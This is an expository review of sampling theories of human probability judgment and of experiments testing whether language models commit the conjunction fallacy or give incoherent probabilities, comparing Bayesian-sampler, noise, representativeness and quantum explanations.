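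*The Autocorrelated Bayesian Sampler* includes simulations that remove one part of the model at a time to test whether each is needed. Without the prior, the model no longer produces conservatism, the pattern of zero and non-zero identities, subadditivity across separate questions or the conjunction fallacy, but it still produces the effects of mentioning typical and atypical examples. With independent samples, it produces the first four effects but not the effects of mentioning examples. Without the stopping rule, it no longer reproduces the finding that wrong answers to hard questions take longer than right ones. The simulations all use the same set of parameters and aim to reproduce the direction of each effect, which is a weaker test than predicting its size.

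## Experiments on people: are judgments built from samples?

In sampling theories, coherent probabilities underlie a person's answers. Nobody can observe these probabilities, so psychologists test for them indirectly. They ask people many related questions about the same events, then check whether one coherent set of probabilities, distorted as a theory describes, could have produced all the answers.

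### Twenty questions about ice and frost

Zhu and colleagues asked 59 students at the University of Warwick about the weather on a random day in England. The questions used two pairs of words, "icy" and "frosty" for rare weather and "normal" and "typical" for common weather. The words in each pair tend to apply to the same days, which is necessary for testing the Bayesian sampler against probability theory plus noise. The students judged each word, its denial, and the combinations of the two with "and", "or" and "if". This made 20 questions per pair, and the students answered all 40 three times. Another 84 students did the same for "cold" and "rainy" and for "windy" and "cloudy", pairs whose words are less closely related.

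Each model used only three free probabilities to account for the answers to the 20 questions about a pair. For ice and frost, these are the probabilities of a day with both, a day with ice alone and a day with frost alone. Suppose they are 0.08, 0.02 and 0.04. Then the probability of ice is 0.10, the probability of "icy or frosty" is 0.14, and the probability of ice given frost is 0.08/0.12, or 0.67. The model can pull these figures toward 0.5, but only by a fixed rule with a few parameters that apply to every question. The claim that judgments are "coherent underneath" is therefore testable, because no three probabilities will fit a student whose answers follow a quite different pattern.

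The best model fit one experiment well and the other moderately well. In *Comparing Probabilistic Accounts of Probability Judgments*, Powell reanalysed the data and found that this model's predictions correlated at 0.88 with individual students' average answers about ice, frost and normal weather, and at 0.69 with those about cold, rain, wind and cloud. A model that used coherent probabilities without any distortion did worse, with correlations of 0.82 and 0.52.

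Zhu and colleagues also compared the theories student by student. In the ice and frost experiment, the Bayesian sampler best fitted the average answers of 40 students, probability theory plus noise best fitted those of 18, and plain relative frequency best fitted those of one. In the cold and rain experiment, the Bayesian sampler was the best fit for 52 of the 84 students. All the models assumed coherent underlying probabilities, so the comparison did not test any theory that denies them.

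The clearest evidence for the Bayesian sampler came from four probabilistic identities that mix simple and conditional probabilities. Probability theory plus noise predicts an average of zero for all four, while the Bayesian sampler predicts positive values for ice and frost and negative values for normal and typical weather. Seven of the eight results differed reliably from zero, all in the direction the Bayesian sampler predicts. For cold, rain, wind and cloud, the same identities were close to zero, which fits both theories because these events are only weakly related.

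Using such similar words also caused a problem, because "normal or typical" can sound like one description given twice. Every model did badly on questions such as "icy or not frosty". When Zhu and colleagues dropped the "or" questions, the Bayesian sampler still led by 37 students to 20.

The result was less clear when the researchers fitted individual answers instead of averages. When they allowed at most 17 samples per judgment, the Bayesian sampler fitted better in both experiments. When they allowed more, the theories tied on ice and frost, and probability theory plus noise fitted most students better on cold and rain. Rounding may explain this. A student who would otherwise give answers between 65 and 70 but always rounds to 70 looks very consistent, and only probability theory plus noise allows answers that are both consistent and biased.

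### How many samples?

Which account does better therefore depends on how many samples people draw. Sundh and colleagues estimated this number from the mean-variance curve. Small samples make this arch-shaped curve taller, and a correction applied after sampling moves its ends inward. They reanalysed both weather experiments and ran two new ones, including one on future events such as an early general election in the UK.

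| Events judged | Participants | Samples per judgment | Shrinkage constant (d) | Individuals with a statistically significant inward shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Icy/frosty, normal/typical | 59 | 2.7 | 0.08 | 21 |
| Cold/rainy, windy/cloudy, warm/snowy | 84 | 6.7 | 0.05 | 4 |
| Further weather events | 69 | 3.1 | 0.08 | 27 |
| One-off future events | 111 | 6.4 | 0.04 | 24 |

The answers formed an arch in all four experiments. This counts against theories in which people apply a fixed rule and then make random errors of constant size. Three to seven samples is also a plausible number for a person to consider. An earlier analysis, *How many instances come to mind when making probability estimates?*, estimated fewer than ten under either theory.

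Zhu and colleagues' fits to individual answers had produced much larger estimates of sample size, with medians of 10 and 48. To compare the two methods, Sundh and colleagues tried both on simulated people with known sample sizes. The older method overestimated sample size by 20 on average, and the new one by less than one. The new method's estimates for single simulated people were still off by about seven in either direction, so it describes groups better than individuals. If real samples are this small, the earlier comparison of individual answers favours the Bayesian sampler.

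The ends of the arch also moved inward in all four experiments, as the Bayesian sampler predicts. When participants were tested individually, the shift was statistically significant for only 76 of the 323. But three answers per question are too few to estimate a person's variance well, and simulated Bayesian samplers often didn't show a significant shift either. The estimates of β, the strength of the prior, ranged from 0.24 to 0.35, close to the 0.27 that Zhu and colleagues had obtained from the use of probability words in English. This agreement is impressive because the two estimates come from entirely different data.

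### A prior, misreading or both?

Using the original weather data, Powell came to a different conclusion. His analysis of average answers supported the Bayesian sampler's account of conditional probabilities. But the theory rules out answers below d or above 1−d, and many students gave such answers. Given his estimates of d, 41% of the answers in the ice and frost experiment and 60% in the cold and rain experiment fell outside the permitted range.

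Rounding could explain some of these answers, so Powell built it into both models and gave each a category for stray answers it couldn't explain. The Bayesian sampler left 43% of the answers unexplained in one experiment and 26% in the other. A model in which people misread their samples left only 11% and 4%. He concluded that people imagine the relevant cases and then misread some of them. This conclusion depends on his assumptions about rounding and stray answers, and he acknowledges that other assumptions might give different results.

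The two analyses give very different estimates of the distortion, d, in the cold and rain experiment. Sundh and colleagues put it at about 0.05, whereas Powell's analysis of average answers put it above 1/3 for 37 students. The gap could arise because people both misread their samples and correct their estimates after sampling, a possibility Sundh and colleagues accept. Misreading biases the averages but leaves the mean-variance curve unchanged, so the curve would reflect only the correction.

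Powell's high values of d are hard for either theory to explain on its own. Under probability theory plus noise, they mean that people misread a third of their own memories, whereas earlier work on the theory usually assumed about a tenth. Powell also estimates that some students drew about 20 samples and had a d of about 0.30, which in the Bayesian sampler implies a β of about 15. These students would be adding about 30 imaginary cases to 20 sampled ones, which is hard to defend as a sensible correction for a small sample.

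### Asking the same person again

If people draw new samples each time they answer, a second answer should contain some new information. The psychologists Edward Vul and Harold Pashler tested this in 2008 by asking people to guess facts about the world twice. The average of a person's two guesses was more accurate than either guess alone, and the benefit was greater when the guesses were three weeks apart. This shows that part of the error is random, but the randomness may not come from sampling, because slips in reporting a fixed estimate would also average out.

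Choices between gambles give a better idea of where people's inconsistency arises. *Noise in Cognition*, a 2025 review, reports that people who face the same two gambles again reverse their choice about 25% of the time if the gambles have similar expected values. When one gamble is plainly better, with a greater chance of the larger prize, they reverse it only 2% to 5% of the time. Pressing the wrong key should be about as common in both cases, so most of the inconsistency must arise while people are working out what they prefer.

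Successive answers are also related. In one experiment, participants tried to press a key every three seconds, a thousand times. The intervals between presses drifted slowly, with occasional large jumps, and large changes tended to follow other large changes. Independent samples would show none of these patterns. A Markov chain Monte Carlo method that runs several chains at once reproduces all three, although its jumps may be less extreme than people's. If the samples behind probability judgments are related in the same way, each one adds less information than an independent sample would. People might then draw more than three to seven samples per judgment but get only as much information as they would from three to seven independent ones.

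Probability matching is another piece of evidence. Suppose one of two buttons is correct on 70% of trials. The best strategy is to press that button every time, but many people press it on only about 70% of trials. Zhu and colleagues point out that people would do this if they imagined a single outcome on each trial and chose accordingly. Someone who imagined three outcomes and went with the majority would press the better button 78% of the time. With five outcomes the figure is 84%, and with 25 it is 98%.

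People choose the better button more often when the rewards are larger, as they would if they drew more samples when more was at stake. Time pressure and mental distraction have the opposite effect. These changes are better evidence for sampling than matching itself is, because a simple rule of choosing each button in proportion to its chance of success would also produce matching.

### Rival explanations of the conjunction fallacy

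The best-known example of the conjunction fallacy is the Linda problem, which Tversky and Kahneman published in 1983. Linda is 31, single, outspoken and very bright. She studied philosophy, and as a student she cared deeply about discrimination and social justice. People judge how probable several statements about her are, including that she is a bank teller and that she is a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. *Irrationality in humans and creativity in AI* reports that 85% of respondents in one version ranked the second statement as more probable.

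The conjunction fallacy usually became less common but rarely disappeared in experiments that kept people from reading "bank teller" as "bank teller who is not a feminist", a reading under which their answer would not be a mistake. Huang, Busemeyer and colleagues (2024) review these experiments in *Bridging the Gap Between Subjective Probability and Probability Judgments*. Some listed "bank teller and not a feminist" as a separate option. The fallacy also occurs with questions about groups, such as whether more Scandinavians have blond hair or have both blond hair and blue eyes.

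*Twin-2K-500* (2025), a dataset of survey answers from over 2,000 people, includes a version in which each participant rated only one of the two statements. On a scale from 1 (extremely improbable) to 6 (extremely probable), "bank teller" averaged 2.43 and "bank teller and active in the feminist movement" averaged 3.38. The results were similar in a second wave. Since no participant saw both statements, the contrast between them cannot have changed how participants interpreted "bank teller".

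Tversky and Kahneman's own explanation is representativeness. People judge how closely Linda resembles a typical member of each group, and she resembles a feminist bank teller more than a bank teller. This explains why her description matters so much, but it does not predict how large the effect should be. Huang and colleagues add that representativeness, like other rules of thumb, does not explain the cancelling biases in the addition law.

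The sampling theories can match the high fallacy rate, but they have trouble explaining the role of the description of Linda. If "bank teller" has an underlying probability of 0.05 and the conjunction 0.04, a person who uses the Bayesian sampler with β = 0.29, three samples for "bank teller" and one for the conjunction will rate the conjunction higher 86% of the time, which is about the observed rate. If feminism is replaced with something that hardly fits Linda, so that the conjunction has an underlying probability of only 0.005, the rate is still 86%, because nearly all the reversals happen when neither set of samples contains a success.

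Observed fallacy rates fall as the conjunction becomes less probable relative to its parts. The sampling theories normally predict this, but the predicted effect almost disappears when samples are this small and events this rare. To explain the Linda problem, the theories probably need to assume that the description affects which cases come to mind. *Noise in Cognition* suggests a possible mechanism, in which people judge cases they have not sampled by their similarity to the few they have. Representativeness would then be part of the sampling process rather than an alternative to it.

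Other psychologists propose that people average the probabilities of the parts, giving more weight to the lower one. If "bank teller" has 0.05 with a weight of 0.8, and "feminist" has 0.85 with a weight of 0.2, the conjunction gets 0.21. This explains the Linda result, and why the added detail has to be likely, without assuming anything about sample sizes. But an average always lies between the two parts, so people should commit the fallacy at least half the time for every pair of events. For some pairs they do so much less often, which the sampling theories can explain if the conjunction is far less probable than either part. The averaging account also does not yet cover conditional probabilities, and Sundh and colleagues' simulations show that adding random error to an averaging model produces a nearly flat line instead of an arch.

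The Bayesian sampler has trouble explaining another kind of result, even with unequal samples. For example, people might judge that a violin graduate, if she is a mountaineer, is more likely to own an umbrella than to give music lessons, yet rate "mountaineer who gives music lessons" as more likely than "mountaineer who owns an umbrella". Researchers have found such reversals, which fit the idea that people respond to how strongly the evidence supports the added detail. The Bayesian sampler pulls all these judgments toward 0.5 without changing the order within each pair, so it cannot produce the reversal on average. The probability theory plus noise model can, with suitable parameters. However, Zhu and colleagues cite findings that stronger support goes with lower fallacy rates overall, which is a problem for the evidential support account.

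Quantum probability models depart furthest from the sampling theories. They borrow the mathematics of quantum physics but do not claim that the brain is a quantum system. In *A Quantum Theoretical Explanation for Probability Judgment Errors*, Busemeyer, Pothos and colleagues use them to explain the conjunction fallacy and several other errors. The simplest version represents a person's state of mind as an arrow and each possible answer as a direction. The probability of an answer is the squared cosine of the angle between the arrow and that answer's direction. To judge a conjunction, the person considers one part first, which turns the arrow to that part's direction, and then considers the other.

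Suppose the arrow for Linda is 20 degrees from "feminist" and 80 degrees from "bank teller", with "feminist" in between. The probabilities are then

P(feminist) = cos²(20°) = 0.88

P(bank teller) = cos²(80°) = 0.03

P(feminist, then bank teller) = cos²(20°) × cos²(60°) = 0.22

In these models, the probability of a conjunction falls between the probabilities of its parts, as it does in people's judgments. Thinking of Linda as a feminist makes it easier to imagine her as a bank teller. Because the order of the steps matters, the models also explain why the share of people who call Bill Clinton honest depends on whether they have just answered the same question about Al Gore. A theory with independent samples for each question can't explain this, but Costello and Watts can reproduce the main order effects by assuming that one question influences which samples come to mind for the next.

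Quantum models did less well than probability theory plus noise on several probabilistic identities, and at first did not include a settled explanation of why answers vary. Huang and colleagues address this variation by adding a sampling process that turns quantum probabilities into answers. Their conference abstract, *Quantum Sequential Sampler*, reports the best performance so far on what was then the largest dataset of probability judgments. They also found that people systematically overestimate probabilities, which a symmetric pull toward 0.5 does not explain.

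In this combined model, people do sample, but from probabilities that aren't coherent in the ordinary sense. "Bank teller" has a lower probability than "feminist, then bank teller" even before any sampling. Evidence that judgments come from samples therefore doesn't by itself show that the underlying probabilities are coherent. The dispute remains open. *Divergent patterns of probabilistic reasoning in humans and GPT-5*, published in 2026, still lists Bayesian, heuristic and quantum explanations as the three main families.

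### Asking people to sample aloud

Some researchers ask people to produce examples one after another, which may show the samples more directly. *Noise in Cognition* describes a study in which participants named people's heights at random. Overall, the heights matched the real distribution fairly well, but each tended to be close to the one before, and the sequences often kept rising or falling for several steps. Sampling methods that move from one possibility to a nearby one reproduced these patterns better than an existing theory of how people try to be random. The University of Warwick's *SAMPLING* project, which did much of this work, has since extended the approach to gambling. Its 2026 paper reports that people sample in a biased way when they generate possible outcomes of risky choices, and that successive outcomes depend on each other.

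The same group compared poker novices, occasional players and experts on judgments of probability in poker. Groups and individuals whose answers were more coherent were also more accurate. A sampling model can explain this, since drawing more samples improves both coherence and accuracy. But the researchers inferred the number of samples from the answers, and experts may simply know more about poker.

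Naming heights aloud is itself a response, and people may not go through the same steps when they silently judge a probability. None of these experiments records the samples behind a particular judgment. Researchers infer them from averages, the spread of repeated answers and the order in which examples come to mind. Sundh and colleagues note that some models without sampling can produce the same arch, including its inward shift, if random noise acts on the logarithm of the odds and is large enough. A person could therefore have a stored credence, with noise of this kind added each time they used it, and give answers that look as though they came from a few samples.

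## Controlled tests: conjunction problems given to language models

Researchers have given language models conjunction problems since 2022. Early models usually made the same mistake as people, while the leading models of late 2026 usually avoid it. Neither result shows how a model arrives at its answer. The Linda problem is so well known that a model may have learned the solution, and a model can get such a problem wrong without drawing any samples.

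### The original experiment

In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, Tversky and Kahneman (1983) described a woman named Linda in a way that fit an active feminist and not a bank teller. In the simplest version, undergraduates chose which was more probable, that Linda is a bank teller or that she is a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. Most chose the conjunction, and reversing the order of the statements made no difference. Tversky and Kahneman then tried what they called "increasingly desperate manipulations" to make people notice the mistake.

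| Version | Participants | Share who favoured the conjunction |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the more probable statement | 142 undergraduates | 85% |
| Rate each statement from 1 to 9 | 119 undergraduates | 82% |
| Rate each, with "bank teller" expanded to "bank teller whether or not she is active in the feminist movement" | 75 undergraduates | 57% |
| Choose which statement to bet on, for $10 | 60 undergraduates | 56% |
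| Rate each statement from 1 to 9 | 64 graduate students with several statistics courses | 36% |

*A review of possible effects of cognitive biases* (2018) describes the hypothesis that people may misread conjunction problems because they understand "and" or "probability" differently from the experimenters. Tversky and Kahneman tested this for "and" with a problem about the tennis player Björn Borg. Most people thought he was more likely to lose the first set but win the match than to lose the first set. Another 56 students marked which statements agreed with each of several lists of sets won and lost. Almost all applied the statements in the strict logical sense, so the wording was clear enough.

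Tversky and Kahneman also compared people who judged both statements with people who saw only one of them. Both groups saw several other statements about Linda as well. The average rankings were nearly the same in the two groups, even among doctoral students in decision science, although Tversky and Kahneman had expected people who saw both statements to notice the overlap and correct themselves. Language models behave quite differently.

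### What each design can show

A prompt that contains both statements tests whether the model applies the conjunction rule to options it can compare, though a model can also pass by recognising a famous puzzle. Passing does not show that the model would order the probabilities correctly if it judged each statement separately. A model that passes might still give "bank teller" 5% in one conversation and the conjunction 12% in another.

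Asking about each statement in a separate conversation prevents the model from comparing them and applying the conjunction rule. Because answers vary, however, a single reversal may be due to chance. Averaging over many answers helps, but it measures something different from individual violations. Costello and Watts point out that averages can break the rule when very few individuals do, and can obey it when many individuals break it.

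New vignettes reduce the risk that the model has seen the answer. Researchers can use them in either format. They offer less protection if they keep the familiar template of a short character sketch followed by a choice between a job and the same job plus a hobby, because a model may have learned to recognise the template.

### The early models

Binz and Schulz (2022), in *Using cognitive psychology to understand GPT-3*, gave GPT-3 the Linda problem, and it chose the conjunction. It also gave the wrong answer people usually give to a problem about births in large and small hospitals, but it was approximately right on a problem about taxis that people tend to get wrong. One answer to a famous problem is weak evidence, and imitation explains GPT-3's answer to the Linda problem at least as well as sampling does, because GPT-3 learned to continue human text and discussions of Linda often report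 that most people choose the conjunction.

*Do Large Language Models Show Decision Heuristics Similar to Humans?* (2023) used a different vignette, in which the choice was whether a woman was more likely to be an artist or an artist who likes to read. ChatGPT, then running GPT-3.5, chose the conjunction in 18 of 20 trials, compared with 10 of 20 people. Its explanations matched details of the description to an artist who likes to read. They sound like representativeness, but they may not reflect what produced the choices. A Bayesian sampler could also produce this result if it drew fewer samples for the conjunction, and one vignette cannot distinguish representativeness from sampling.

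*Humans in Humans Out* (2023) gave GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 61 reasoning and decision problems, including a ranking version of the Linda problem. The researchers reworded some of the problems because the originals might have been common in the training data. According to the paper's subtitle, the models were converging on human common sense "in both success and failure", which is roughly what imitating human text would produce.

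### Right on the original, wrong on a copy

By 2024 models often solved the Linda problem, and researchers began to ask whether they could also solve altered versions of it. In *A Peek into Token Bias*, Jiang, Xie, Hao and colleagues (2024) changed names and other surface details. In one version, Linda becomes Bob, a 29-year-old cyclist and conservation volunteer, and the model must judge whether it is more probable that he works for a renewable energy company or that he does so and belongs to a local environmental group. The logic is the same, so a model that reasons from the conjunction rule should do equally well on the original and the altered version. Jiang and colleagues concluded that models relied heavily on familiar wording and were "not yet genuine reasoners".

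Chadimová, Jurášek and Kliegr (2024), in *Meaningless is better*, replaced words likely to trigger the conjunction fallacy with meaningless strings, and models then committed it less often on a modified Linda task. The representativeness account predicts this, because a meaningless string cannot resemble the description of a person. But the result does not rule out sampling accounts, since hiding what a statement is about also changes how probable it seems.

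Another way to detect memorisation is to make the problem trivial. *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025) adds to the description that Linda is active in the feminist movement. The two options are now that she is a bank teller and that she is active in the feminist movement, so neither is a conjunction and the second is certain. The paper nevertheless gives the reply of o1, an early reasoning model from OpenAI, as an example of "reasoning delirium", one of several ways in which the original puzzle can corrupt a model's answer to the altered one. Long reasoning does little to prevent this error if the model is reasoning about the original puzzle.

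The sharpest contrast comes from Jev, a more recent model for automated decisions that returns choices and probabilities instead of text. Imperatrice, Kameneva and colleagues (2026), in *Are AI Decision Models Biased?*, gave it a well-known conjunction problem 500 times and an edited version another 500 times. Both versions asked whether a person was more likely to have a certain job, or to have that job and belong to an activist group. Jev chose the correct option every time on the original but never on the edited version, where it gave that option an average probability of less than 3%.

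A few samples and a prior do not easily explain this result. On the sampling theories, the error rate can approach 100% if both statements are nearly impossible and the conjunction gets fewer samples, but then Jev should also have made the error on the original problem most of the time. A simpler explanation is that Jev had learned the answer to the original and judged the copy by resemblance. The 500 repetitions show that the behaviour is stable, but only for one pair of problems.

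Imperatrice and colleagues therefore collected 15,000 more responses on 30 conjunction tasks. Jev broke the conjunction rule in 54% of them, and its accuracy varied widely with the wording of the task and the order of the options. The strong dependence on wording is evidence against guessing, which an overall rate near one half might otherwise suggest. The order of the options had no effect on people in Tversky and Kahneman's experiment.

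### GPT-5 on the 2020 election

*Divergent patterns of probabilistic reasoning in humans and GPT-5*, by Imannezhad, Pothos and Wills, uses election results instead of character sketches. In an earlier study by Huang and colleagues, Americans judged how likely Biden and Trump were to win various states in 2020, alone and in combination. Imannezhad and colleagues gave GPT-5 the same 78 questions in 553 sessions. They began each session by assigning GPT-5 the age, gender, education and home state of one of the original participants. They asked it for first impressions and told it to answer as if the result were still unknown.

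| | People | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Judgments of "A and B" that exceeded A, B or both | 58.5% | 18.8% |
| Share of these errors that exceeded both | 37.0% | 0.5% |
| Judgments of "A or B" that fell below A, B or both | 57.5% | 18.7% |

Each prompt included GPT-5's last seven answers, so the sessions fall between a single prompt and separate conversations. Those answers sometimes included one about part of a conjunction, but often did not. GPT-5 used the default medium reasoning effort throughout, so the experiment does not show how much reasoning helped.

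Imannezhad and colleagues argue that GPT-5's errors are not noise, because it almost never rated a conjunction as more probable than both of its parts, and sessions with more conjunction errors also had more disjunction errors. The correlation between the two kinds of error was 0.97, compared with 0.03 in people. They think the pattern resembles early quantum models of judgment, which allow a conjunction to exceed one part but not both.

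Both patterns have a more ordinary explanation. On average, GPT-5 gave Biden about a 32% chance of winning Ohio and 9% of winning Missouri. Its estimate for winning both states counted as an error if it exceeded 9%, but as the more serious kind only if it exceeded 32%. Small inaccuracies from almost any source would therefore tend to produce only the less serious kind.

The correlation may follow from simple consistency between an event and its opposite. If Trump doesn't win Ohio or Missouri, Biden wins both. Suppose a model always makes opposites add up to 1. Then

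P(A) − P(A or B) = P(not-A and not-B) − P(not-A)

The left side is the size of a disjunction error, and the right side is the size of a conjunction error about the opposite events. The questionnaire covered every combination of candidates for each pair of states, so each disjunction error would have a matching conjunction error of the same size, and the two error rates would be equal. GPT-5's rates were 18.8% and 18.7%. Its probabilities for Biden and Trump in a given state added up to almost exactly 1. This was easy because the six questions about single states came first and all fitted within the seven answers available to it.

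If GPT-5 drew fresh samples for every question, its answers would not normally produce such tidy sums, so the result counts against the simplest form of the sampling account. It also counts against the idea that GPT-5 was imitating human answers. GPT-5 made different errors from the people whose profiles it received, and its error rates depended on which states it was judging but hardly at all on the profile.

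### New sketches, judged together and apart

The most informative recent experiment uses new vignettes and both formats. For *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, Jhang (2026) wrote 20 character sketches, each with a statement that fits the person and a less likely one. For example, Tomasz spends his weekends hiking with a camera and a notebook of bird sightings. The fitting statement is that he belongs to a birdwatching club, and the less likely one is that he drives a long-haul truck.

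Jhang asked each model for the probability of the unlikely statement and of the conjunction, either in separate conversations or together in one prompt. The table gives the average probability of the conjunction minus that of the unlikely statement, in percentage points. A positive number means the model's averages break the conjunction rule.

| Model | Separate conversations | One prompt |
|---|---|---|
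| GPT-6.1 Sol | −1.4 | −3.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | −1.5 | −3.8 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, low reasoning | +0.1 | −3.3 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, high reasoning | −1.1 | −4.5 |
| gpt-oss-120b | +9.6 | −7.8 |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning off | +13.0 | −2.8 |

GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash no longer commit the conjunction fallacy on average, even with new sketches and only one statement per conversation. Gemini's +0.1 at the low setting is indistinguishable from zero. Memorising the answer to the Linda problem would not be enough to produce these results, because a single statement does not present a recognisable puzzle. The models may still commit the fallacy on particular sketches.

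The two open-weight models, gpt-oss-120b and Qwen3-8B, clearly commit the error when the two statements are presented in separate conversations, with 95% intervals of 3 to 17 points for gpt-oss-120b and 8 to 19 for Qwen3-8B. When both statements are in one prompt, their averages are consistent with the rule, although Qwen3-8B's −2.8 is within the margin of error. Someone who tested them only this way would conclude that they avoid the fallacy.

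Step-by-step reasoning does not fully explain the differences between models. Qwen3-8B did worst with its reasoning switched off, but gpt-oss-120b is a reasoning model and still made large errors. Raising Gemini's reasoning setting lowered its figures by only about one point in each format. Jhang collected part of the high-reasoning data later, so that difference may have another cause.

Jhang also asked the models for five weighted estimates in a single reply and averaged them. This did not reliably change the gap for any model. Each estimate in a reply can influence the next, so averaging them does not replace asking again in a new conversation.

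### Which explanation fits?

Misreading the statements is a poor explanation for the errors of gpt-oss-120b and Qwen3-8B. A reader is most likely to take "drives a truck" to mean "drives a truck and does not belong to a birdwatching club" when both statements are side by side. The errors should therefore be larger when both statements appear in a single prompt, but they occur only when the statements are in separate conversations. Simple imitation of people is also a poor explanation, because people make the mistake about equally often in both formats.

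The difference between the formats fits one version of the sampling account. A model that used the same samples for both statements in a prompt could never rate the conjunction higher, but in separate conversations it would need new samples each time. A model that knows the conjunction rule and applies it when it sees both statements would show the same difference, as would a model that wrote down one probability and adjusted the next to match. Jhang notes that the comparison cannot isolate the cause, because the formats also differ in the number of calls.

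New samples alone cannot explain the positive averages, which the Bayesian sampler produces only if it draws fewer samples for the conjunction. Suppose the underlying probabilities are 0.05 for driving a truck and 0.04 for the conjunction. With β = 1, five samples for driving a truck and two for the conjunction, the average judgments are 0.18 and 0.27. The gap of about 9 points is close to that of gpt-oss-120b. But it is not obvious that a language model would draw fewer samples for a conjunction, as people supposedly do to save time.

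With those settings, this explanation also predicts that no individual answer will be below 14% for driving a truck or 25% for the conjunction. A few answers of 2% or 3% would rule out those settings.

GPT-6.1 Sol's gap narrows from 3.9 points in one prompt to 1.4 in separate conversations. A pull toward 0.5 would narrow gaps in this way, but one published answer is hard to reconcile with a pull that strong. If the 3.9-point gap reflects the underlying probabilities, the shrinkage constant d would have to be about 0.32, and no answer could be lower than that. Yet GPT-6.1 Sol gave 2% to the statement that Tomasz drives a truck and belongs to a birdwatching club. A Bayesian sampler needs at least 48 samples to go as low as 2% if β = 1, or 13 if β = 0.27, the value Zhu and colleagues estimated for people. With 48 samples, the prior would have almost no effect.

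Representativeness remains a strong candidate for explaining the two open-weight models' errors. Belonging to a birdwatching club fits Tomasz so well that adding it may make an unlikely job seem more plausible. Replacing the club with something that doesn't suit him, such as collecting sports cars, would help to distinguish this explanation from unequal samples. The gap should disappear or reverse if the errors come from resemblance, but most of it should remain if they come from unequal samples. In the example above, lowering the underlying probability of the conjunction from 0.04 to 0.005 reduces the gap only from 9 points to 7. All 20 of Jhang's sketches add a detail that fits, so they cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

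## Controlled tests: do a model's related probabilities agree?

The conjunction rule compares only two probabilities, and a model can satisfy it while breaking other laws of probability. A stricter test is to ask the model for several related probabilities in separate conversations and check whether the answers are consistent. The Bayesian sampler predicts a particular pattern of inconsistency, so these tests can also show whether a model's errors resemble those of a person who judges from a few samples.

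### The first test of the sampling account

*Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models* (Zhu and Griffiths, 2024) was the first paper to apply the sampling theories to language models. Zhu is also the first author of the Bayesian sampler paper. Zhu and Griffiths tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and the 7-billion and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 on 24 pairs of events. Half the pairs were about the weather on a random day in England in 2025, such as "icy" and "snowy". The rest were about politics and society, such as Britain and Greece leaving the EU.

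For each pair, the researchers asked the models for the probability of A, B, "A and B", "A and not-B", "B and not-A" and "A or B", and told them to reply only with a number between 0 and 1. They ran every question at temperature 0 and five times at temperature 1. They then combined the answers into eight probabilistic identities, which differ in the number of positive terms minus the number of negative terms.

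| Surplus of positive terms | Coherent answers | Bayesian sampler, on average | A model that always answers 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | d | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0 | 2d | 1 |

All four models followed the pattern in the third column. The balanced identities came out near zero, and the deviations grew with the surplus. Repeated answers had the highest variance for events whose average answer was near 0.5, the same arch-shaped pattern that Sundh and colleagues found in people. Within each family, the larger model deviated less from zero and its repeated answers varied less.

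The arch is weaker evidence than it looks. Any set of answers between 0 and 1 with mean m has a variance of at most m(1−m), so the variance must fall to zero as the mean approaches 0 or 1, whatever process produces the answers. Five repeats also give only a rough estimate of the variance.

The choice of questions also limits the conclusions. The models judged no conditional probabilities, which are needed to tell the Bayesian sampler apart from probability theory plus noise, and Zhu and Griffiths accept that their data do not distinguish the two. The models also did not judge simple negations such as "not icy". A model that added 0.05 to every answer would produce the same pattern of identities, but its answers for A and not-A would add up to 1.10, while both sampling theories predict that they add up to 1 on average.

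### From next-word prediction to a prior

Zhu and Griffiths also offer a reason why a network trained to predict the next word might behave like a Bayesian sampler. They start from a theorem by the mathematician Bruno de Finetti. Suppose someone predicts a series of coin tosses that could go on forever, and treats the order of past tosses as irrelevant. De Finetti proved that their predictions match those of a person who has a prior over the coin's bias and updates it by Bayes' rule, even if the predictor never thinks about a bias.

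In a language model, the event's underlying probability p takes the place of the coin's bias:

P(answer | prompt) = ∫ P(answer | p) f(p | prompt) dp

Here f(p | prompt) is a distribution over the possible values of p, given the prompt. Zhu and Griffiths assume that the model reports p truthfully and gives its most probable answer, so the answer is the mode, or peak, of f. They then treat the mode as roughly equal to the mean, which gives an expression of the same form as the Bayesian sampler's judgment. The prompt supplies the evidence that mental samples supply in a person.

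Zhu and Griffiths present this as a conjecture, and it has several gaps. De Finetti's theorem assumes that order doesn't matter, which is plainly false of words in a sentence. They acknowledge this and suggest that the assumption may still be a useful approximation at the level of meaning.

Replacing the mode with the mean is a bigger problem, because the pull toward 0.5 depends on which of the two is reported. After one success in five samples, a Bayesian sampler with β = 1 has a distribution with a mean of 2/7 (0.29) and a mode of 1/5 (0.20), which is the relative frequency. A model that reported modes would show no pull toward 0.5 when β = 1, and with a β below 1 its answers would generally be more extreme than the relative frequency.

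The derivation also doesn't explain why predicting text would teach a network to give a conjunction the same generic prior as its parts. That shared prior is why the Bayesian sampler's average answers are incoherent.

### Imitation or hedging?

A simpler explanation is that language models copy people. Their training text contains many human estimates of probability, so they might reproduce the usual errors without making a judgment of their own. Larger models are better at imitating text, yet they deviated less from coherence. Copying could still explain this if they are also better at imitating well-informed writers.

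More recent models do not closely match human answers. Kamath, Madathil and colleagues (2026), in *Humans and LLMs Diverge on Probabilistic Inferences*, turned 105 questions from an existing test of common sense into 210 short inferences, such as from "The tire on my bike was flat" to "I pumped air into the tire". Between 25 and 30 people rated how likely each conclusion was, and eight reasoning models rated each one 30 times. The models agreed fairly well with people about very likely and very unlikely conclusions but not about those in between. Their answers also varied less than people's on nearly every item. Raising the temperature did not fix this, because models often began to produce endless random text before their answers became as varied as people's.

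This counts against simple imitation, with two reservations. The human variation is between different people, but the sampling theories are about one person answering repeatedly. The eight models also had extra training in reasoning, so their results provide little evidence about whether Llama 2 was imitating people.

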